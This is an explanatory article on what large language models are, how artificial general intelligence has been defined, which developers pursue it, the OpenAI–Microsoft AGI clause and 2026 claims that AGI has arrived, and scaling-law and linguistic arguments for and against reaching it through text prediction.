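# Artificial general intelligence as the aim of large language model developers, and how close current models are to it

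## What is a large language model, and what does artificial general intelligence mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. LLMs are a type of generative model, the class of models that produce new text, images, sound or video. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made AGI its stated mission, and several of its competitors pursue the same aim under that name or a similar one. How close they are depends partly on what their models can do and partly on the threshold for AGI, which people set at very different levels.

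### How developers build and run a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To use made-up figures, a model given the text "She filled the kettle and made a cup of" might assign "tea" a probability of 0.80, "coffee" 0.12 and "hot" (as in hot chocolate) 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.05 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

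In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run this calculation over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position they compare the prediction with the token that really follows and calculate a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, if the sentence continues with "tea", and −ln 0.12, or about 2.12, if it continues with "coffee". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers can use almost any text they can get, because the next token serves as the correct answer and nobody has to label the data. To write, the software runs the same calculation, picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text.

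Much of the progress up to 2024 came from doing this on a larger scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI systems, calls 2019 to 2024 the years of "pretraining scaling". Models built on the Transformer, a network design from 2017, kept scoring higher on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as developers added text and computing power without further changing the design.

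A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations in which a good answer follows each request. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people or from a second model that imitates people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, they can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

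Reinforcement learning of this kind also produced what developers call reasoning models. In 2022 researchers found that models did better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, do this at length without being asked. *ARC-AGI-3* treats these models as the start of a separate way of scaling, which uses extra computing power for answering rather than pretraining.

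Ordinary use of a model after training does not change its weights. Whatever the model learns from a conversation is held in its context, the text it can read at one time, which includes the user's prompt and all earlier turns. This information is lost when the context is cleared, unless something outside the model has saved it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time.

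A large language model usually acts through a harness, the software around the model. The harness turns a text predictor into an agent, which acts over many steps and receives the results. Say a user asks for a fix to a faulty program. The model writes a request, in an agreed format, to open a file, and the harness opens it and pastes its contents into the context. The model then writes a correction, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and pastes in any error messages. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost. For long jobs, the harness may also store notes and feed them back to the model later.

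Built-in tools make it harder to say how intelligent a model is. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because companies often do not disclose the system's components. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software and tools around it, so the same model can seem more intelligent when given better tools. For example, a system with web access that answers history questions correctly may have shown only that it can search.

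### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" predates large language models. It first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an uncontrollable arms race. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. His criterion was whether the machine could replace people at their jobs, which is close to OpenAI's later definition.

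Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", but Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. The earlier date is probably safer, because Goertzel also misdates the book's publication to 2005. Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence* at the end of November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007.

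Goertzel avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a name for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess so well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked "general" because it recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. They said an AGI should solve problems in any domain, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them. They admitted that the subject had a bad reputation, like the search for perpetual motion, and that none of the approaches in the book had succeeded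 yet. Their list of eight broad approaches included neural networks but not text prediction, though they allowed that AGI might arrive by some method unrelated to any of the eight.

### Three families of definition

Since then definitions have multiplied, but most of those in current use fall into three families.

Economic definitions of AGI focus on what work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" means doing better than humans, not just matching them, though the Charter does not specify whether the comparison is with the typical worker or the best one. "Most" allows for some failures. The definition is attractive because wages and prices can serve as a measure, but some abilities have no clear price. Also,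 if "work" means work actually done in the economy, then laws, habits and costs could delay AGI however capable the systems are.

Cognitive definitions instead define AGI by the range of a system's mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of ability tests. The list has ten components, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10% of the score, and only 100% signifies AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional know-how because they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Cognitive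 definitions also differ in which people they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues, who also list ten faculties, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than "well-educated" suggests.

Definitions in the learning family concern how a system acquires skills rather than which skills it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea goes back to a 2019 paper in which François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, treats intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems play a game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls the automation of most valuable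 work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any chosen task. That objection is fair if the question is about intelligence, but it has less force for somebody who wants to know whether a machine will take over their job, since the employer will not care how much practice the machine needed.

None of the three families of definitions requires consciousness (the capacity for subjective experience). Gubrud wrote in 1997 that artificial general intelligence systems need not be conscious.

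### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

All three definitions set a single threshold for AGI. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead proposed a series of levels, like those used for self-driving cars. The Google DeepMind team, which included Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that all of them stressed generality to some degree, but some left out performance. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do at that standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, had argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI because they could attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a system can attempt tasks such as mathematics but is not reliably correct.

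"Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems into a grid with six levels of performance and two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". "General" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
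| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

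From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. A general system must reach the threshold on most tasks, and it may do far better on some. The models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall grade was Emerging. The top general level is superintelligence, which means doing a wide range of tasks better than any human can, whereas AGI matches people.

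Morris and colleagues think that level 2 of their scale fits most earlier conceptions of AGI, including Legg's, but they match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to level 4. That match is debatable, because the definition is closer to level 2 or 3 if "outperform humans" means outperforming the typical worker in each occupation.

Google DeepMind has published no newer placement in this framework. A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 gradings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) restates the levels and reports that on this account systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging. Burnell and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original paper, present their work as a follow-up, but they profile only hypothetical systems and give no current model a level. The "Emerging AGI" grade is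 therefore three years old and applies to models that developers have long since replaced.

Issuing a new rating is difficult in practice because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make up the general column, or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high, though probably not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the column because it treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

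### One system under several definitions

A hypothetical AI system, trained on vast records of office, legal, medical and engineering work, can run unattended for days and outperforms the typical professional in occupations that make up 60% of the economy by value. Its weights never change after release, and it carries nothing over from one assignment to the next. It needs 500 moves to solve an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions, while a person new to the game needs 40.

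This system is AGI by OpenAI's wording, assuming that "humans" means typical workers and "most" means more than half. It is not AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores zero for long-term memory storage and so cannot get above 90% overall. It falls far short of the learning definition, and doing better at office work would not change that. Whether it qualifies under the Levels of AGI is unclear. It is at least Competent at a great many tasks, but "general" is supposed to include learning new skills, and nobody has said how much a failure to do so should count.

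The measures also disagree about real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five ways of measuring AGI to test the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the measure based on task performance supported the claim. The Levels framework, the psychological test battery and the learning-efficiency approach did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The disagreement among the measures is likely to last longer, because improving the models does not settle whether AGI should be measured by work, breadth of ability or speed of learning.

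## Who says they are building AGI, and what do they say they have reached?

Human-like general thinking is a goal of some developers of generative models, rather than of the models themselves. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning includes a measure of general intelligence. Some companies use these methods because they expect general intelligence to result, while others train models to make pictures or music and expect nothing more. What a company sells can differ from what it hopes to build, since customers mostly pay for help with particular jobs.

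### Training, ambition and product

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the term "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks, not in any claim about the model. The announcement credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). It also describes training for office work, such as leaving unneeded information out of a document. OpenAI sells the model as able to fill in online forms, update customer records, write and test software and prepare presentations.

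In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, who co-founded the company, traces his interest in AI to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing replaced the question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test of whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. He doubted that anyone could write down all the rules needed to pass, and suggested building a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. As a young programmer, Brockman was struck by the idea that such a machine might solve problems that no programmer knew how to solve.

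That plan aims for human-level results, and the machine need not think as people do to produce them. Brockman told Stratechery that he regards the internal workings as details, including whether a model stores memories in its weights or in a file of notes. He cares more about whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs.

### The developers' stated aims

OpenAI states the aim most directly. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled a commercial company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI says both have the same mission. OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission in a public policy agenda that June.

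Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also uses the term AGI, and says that AI and ultimately AGI could bring one of the greatest transformations in history. Its Levels of AGI framework also grades systems by how well they perform.

Other companies pursue something similar under different names. Before its reorganisation, OpenAI described Anthropic and xAI as fellow "AGI labs", but neither puts the term at the centre of its mission. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says it wants the world to pass safely through the transition to "transformative AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he preferred the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Most definitions of AGI require less than this. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023,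 said its purpose was to understand the universe.

Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, and by mid-2025 he was describing the goal as "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft did not have the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners until October 2025, when it announced new terms with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Within weeks its AI division had set up a team to work on what it called "humanist superintelligence".

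Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek uses AGI in its company motto, and Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described AGI as his company's goal. Unusually, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has described its vision as making machines think like humans. Taken literally, this aim covers how machines think as well as the results they produce, but the phrase doesn't specify how to test whether a model reasons like a person.

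Several of the largest language model developers say they aim to build AGI, but many other generative AI companies do not. For example, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, describes its purpose as expanding people's powers of imagination.

### How OpenAI's account of AGI has changed

OpenAI's own definition of AGI has changed. Its 2018 Charter set the standard as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A year later, in a post by Brockman announcing Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. Brockman compared it to a tool combining the skills of Marie Curie, Turing and Bach. A system could meet one of these standards without meeting the other. It might do most paid jobs better than the people who hold them but not match the best physicist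 alive, or have expert knowledge of twenty sciences but be unable to manage a warehouse.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It uses the term AGI twice, while the company's Charter, which is about half as long, uses it 12 times. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI cares less about AGI than it once did and more about spreading its technology widely. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a similar shift, from the long-term risks of AGI towards present questions about who holds power and who benefits from automation.

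The change is smaller than the word count suggests, and the ambition has hardly shrunk. Altman repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He also writes about putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible and about the danger that a few companies might control superintelligence.

More substantially, Altman's new document omits a promise that OpenAI made in the Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but he names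 no condition that would oblige it to stop.

On his personal blog the same month, Altman gave a reason for the change of emphasis. Desmarais quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, money also depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Building a product was the most obvious way to raise the money, OpenAI said, but would change its focus. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to fund building AGI, and that OpenAI had no obligation to license any given technology.

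By 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI said that Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". The exclusion was originally meant to prevent the commercial use of a potentially very powerful technology, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report.

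The arrangement let OpenAI's board end much of Microsoft's benefit from their contract by declaring that the company had reached AGI, which was only vaguely defined. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to give a board such a specific decision, but that he saw no legal obstacle. He also thought the nonprofit's mission could bring it into a "big dispute" with Microsoft, which wanted profit. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thought the argument about who should decide was a distraction because it rested on the assumption that AGI was possible.

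OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI had capped what those investors could earn, and this sum would be enough to pay them in full.

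The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion profit condition as an addition to the older standard, which required systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Many later accounts treat the $100 billion as the whole definition. The reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, which leaves room for argument about forecasts. But OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029, so declaring AGI early would have been hard to defend. The condition gave investors reasonable protection, but it is a poor measure of general ability because profits also depend on prices, competitors and the cost of running the models.

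Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not expect OpenAI to meet the contractual definition of AGI any time soon, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "benchmark hacking".

In October 2025 the two companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. The new terms also reduced what a declaration could change. Microsoft, which then held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial company, secured rights to its models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. Three things still depended on the panel's verdict or on the arrival of AGI:

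- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud service would remain the only one through which other companies' software could call OpenAI's models, until AGI.

A joint statement on 27 February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions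 on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

### The claims of September 2026

Four months after the clause ended, Brockman told reporters at a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had more or less arrived. He called the model a "generational leap", said that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

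Brockman's other remarks that day varied in strength. The firmest was "I think we're there", but he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which takes the quote from the Washington Post. More cautiously, he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected a single decisive moment, but said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Gizmodo, quoting Wired, reports his suggestion that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time.

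When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Both remarks come from Frederic Lardinois's report for The New Stack, which *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes.

Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion, and he did not say what threshold he had in mind. A company can work towards a "mission concept" without defining it precisely, but then nobody can check whether the company has reached it. Under the terms of the previous October, a declaration would have gone to the expert panel. By September, no outsider had to examine such a claim, and OpenAI had no contractual reason to make or avoid one.

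The evidence OpenAI published at the launch did not closely match its own definition either. It included a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, using OpenAI's own harness, and many results in mathematics, coding and computer security. The Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for such work was missing. Brockman's case rested more on computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. Forlini notes that Anthropic had already released a trial version of this in 2024. But developers had mostly relied on special connectors between models and individual programs, and many programs had no way to attach one. A model that can operate any program is more general in what it can attempt, but not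 necessarily reliable at completing the work.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," naming Astra as the milestone. The Free Press Journal reports that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, on which OpenAI had trained the model, and said another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. AI researchers quickly disputed his claim that AGI had arrived. Huang did not define AGI in the remarks the newspaper reports, and his company sells the hardware he credited.

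### From AGI to superintelligence

While Brockman and Huang were announcing AGI, other executives had been moving away from the term. Altman said in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term", and OpenAI began to talk more about building an AI that could do research on its own. Gizmodo also reports that Dario Amodei has "always disliked" the term and that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calls it "outdated".

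Some in the industry explain the change by saying that their goals now go beyond AGI. Gizmodo's explanation, published around the start of 2026, was that language models cannot reach AGI and that companies were quietly withdrawing a promise. The models that Brockman and Huang were praising came out after that article. Several of the people Gizmodo quoted complained simply that nobody agreed on what the term meant.

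The term "superintelligence" has since spread, partly for political reasons. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". About a month later Zuckerberg, speaking for Meta, and Musk, speaking for Tesla and SpaceX, did the same on calls with investors, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept saying "AI". *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, a Tom's Guide article that draws on a CNBC report, objects that the word normally describes AI that substantially exceeds human abilities across a broad range of activities.

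In this usage, "superintelligence" replaces "AI", not "AGI". An executive who calls an existing product superintelligence is not claiming that it has passed some threshold beyond AGI, though a listener could easily think so. Altman uses the word differently in *Our principles*, where he writes about superintelligence as something a few companies might control in the future.

### Is "AGI" a marketing term?

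Siegler argues that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was treating it as one. He blames OpenAI for inflating the word for years, partly through the Microsoft clause. He also calls the announcement flippant, because headlines about a new era would suggest overnight changes that were not going to happen. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products to businesses, has called AGI marketing "hypnosis" and says he is extremely suspicious of anyone who promotes it.

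A broader criticism is that the mission provides cover for ordinary commercial decisions. Nonprofit groups that campaigned against OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 argued that the company had put shipping products ahead of safety and drifted from its promise to benefit humanity (Fortune, 2025). Some former employees also opposed the plan, as did Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it. The Decoder makes a similar point about Altman's 2026 principles. Altman contrasts control by a few companies with power in the hands of the people, but he takes people to have power if they have access to AGI, even if few companies provide it. OpenAI could therefore remain a dominant supplier and still call the result decentralisation.

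OpenAI has said since 2019, with little change, that its business exists to pay for its mission. Altman acknowledges that buying huge amounts of computing power looks odd while revenue is relatively small, but says OpenAI does so because it believes in universal prosperity, which will need cheap and plentiful AI. Brockman told Stratechery that the company has kept the same mission while changing its legal structure. He cited the cancellation of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as an example of dropping an impressive product to concentrate on the mission. The example is weak evidence of commitment to the mission, because business customers also pay for the work OpenAI chose to concentrate on, so a company interested only in revenue might have made the same choice.

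Brockman also denies that OpenAI promotes its models as superhuman. When the interviewer remarked that the Astra announcement was matter-of-fact and full of practical uses, he said the company thinks carefully about whether to describe AI as a person or a tool, because it wants people to keep oversight and control permanently. The announcement's tone is consistent with what he said, but the talk of a new era took place at the press briefing, where it was likely to become the headline.

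OpenAI set out its goal of AGI in its Charter more than four years before it released ChatGPT, so the goal cannot have begun as an advertisement for ChatGPT. The statements that AGI has arrived came at a product launch, from the president of the company selling the model and from the supplier of its chips. They may be right, but both companies benefit if people believe the claim, which is a reason to judge it by tests that neither controls.

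## Why would predicting text lead to general intelligence, and why do some researchers doubt it?

Developers who pursue AGI through language models reason that a model needs to know a lot about the world to predict varied text well, that prediction improves steadily with more data and computing power, and that one such model can do many different tasks. Most critics accept that the models are useful but doubt that learning from what people have written is enough to reach general intelligence.

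### What accurate prediction requires

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The tap ran at 2 litres a minute, so after 4 minutes the bucket held 8 litres." A model that has learned only that a digit comes next might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A model that can multiply might give "8" a probability of 0.95, for a penalty of about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, so it favours multiplication over guessing, although nobody set arithmetic as a goal. In the same way, training on detective stories favours keeping track of who knows what, and training on computer code favours working out what the program does.

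This pressure does not guarantee understanding, because a model may find a shortcut that works nearly as well. Researchers have found examples of both outcomes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a model on the turns that taxis took through New York. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map they implied included streets that could not exist, and the model handled detours badly. Low error on familiar text therefore does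 not establish whether a model has learned an accurate picture of the subject or one that fails when conditions change.

### How error falls with scale

The second part of the case is a measured regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and recorded the loss, which is the average penalty per token on text held back from training. With enough data, the loss followed a power law:

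L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word position, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. A model with 100 million weights should have a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion weights about 2.38. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gives the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 5.9% to 9.3%.

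Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights. The equivalent law for computing power has an exponent of only 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation, even when developers split it optimally between a larger model and more training.

The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a company can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate what a much more expensive model will achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the network's shape hardly mattered, since a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Progress on one collection of text also carried over to others. Their models did somewhat worse on books and Wikipedia than on the kind of web pages they had trained on, but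 the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of GPT-3. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should instead grow about as fast as the model. Their model with 70 billion weights outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion because they had trained it on far more text.

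Scaling laws do not establish that predicting text will lead to AGI. Loss has to level off above zero, since nobody could predict every word that people write. There is also no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out, so extending the curve relies on past experience rather than theory. The greater difficulty is that loss is an average over all tokens. Learning to multiply improves the prediction of very few of them, so a smooth loss curve does not show which abilities a larger model will gain, or when.

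### From GPT-2 to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

OpenAI's GPT-2 gave the first strong sign that one text predictor could do many jobs. In 2019 developers usually collected labelled examples for each task and trained a separate system on them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argued that the web already contains demonstrations of tasks. For example, some pages give a French sentence followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts those pages well must have learned something about translating.

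OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million web pages and then tested it on tasks without further training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web write that before a short version. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 worked examples. Its translations were poor, and it answered only about 4% of the questions on a factual test correctly. GPT-2 could attempt many kinds of tasks but did only some of them well. GPT-3, released in 2020 and about a hundred times larger, did much better, especially with a few examples in the prompt.

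In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4, a model trained to predict text, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. They had spent months with an early version of the model and tried to invent problems it could not have memorised. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book, with the laptop on top. It also wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn.

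The paper's evidence was suggestive rather than strong. It relied heavily on selected examples, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same unreleased version or check its training data for problems similar to those in the tests. But Bubeck and colleagues openly reported the model's failures. It made mistakes in simple arithmetic when it answered immediately, planned badly when the end of a text had to fit the beginning, invented facts, and could not learn from experience after training.

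Developers have since addressed most of that list by adding reasoning training, tools and stored notes to text prediction. The main exception is still lasting learning after release. The success of recent models is therefore good evidence that text prediction is a useful foundation, but much weaker evidence that it would have been enough alone.

The range of tasks a model can do is also separate from whether it has some inner quality called intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose judging models by generality, which they first define as expected performance across a range of tasks. They add that an average can mislead, because a system that fails only at the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails at trivial ones. By that standard, GPT-2 showed that a single model could cover many tasks, and researchers have since argued about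 reliability.

### Emily Bender and form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the first step, from predicting text to knowing what it is about. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the link between the form of language (marks or sounds) and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that link.

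Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, where two stranded people send each other messages. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. It gets by in small talk, but then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not give useful advice.

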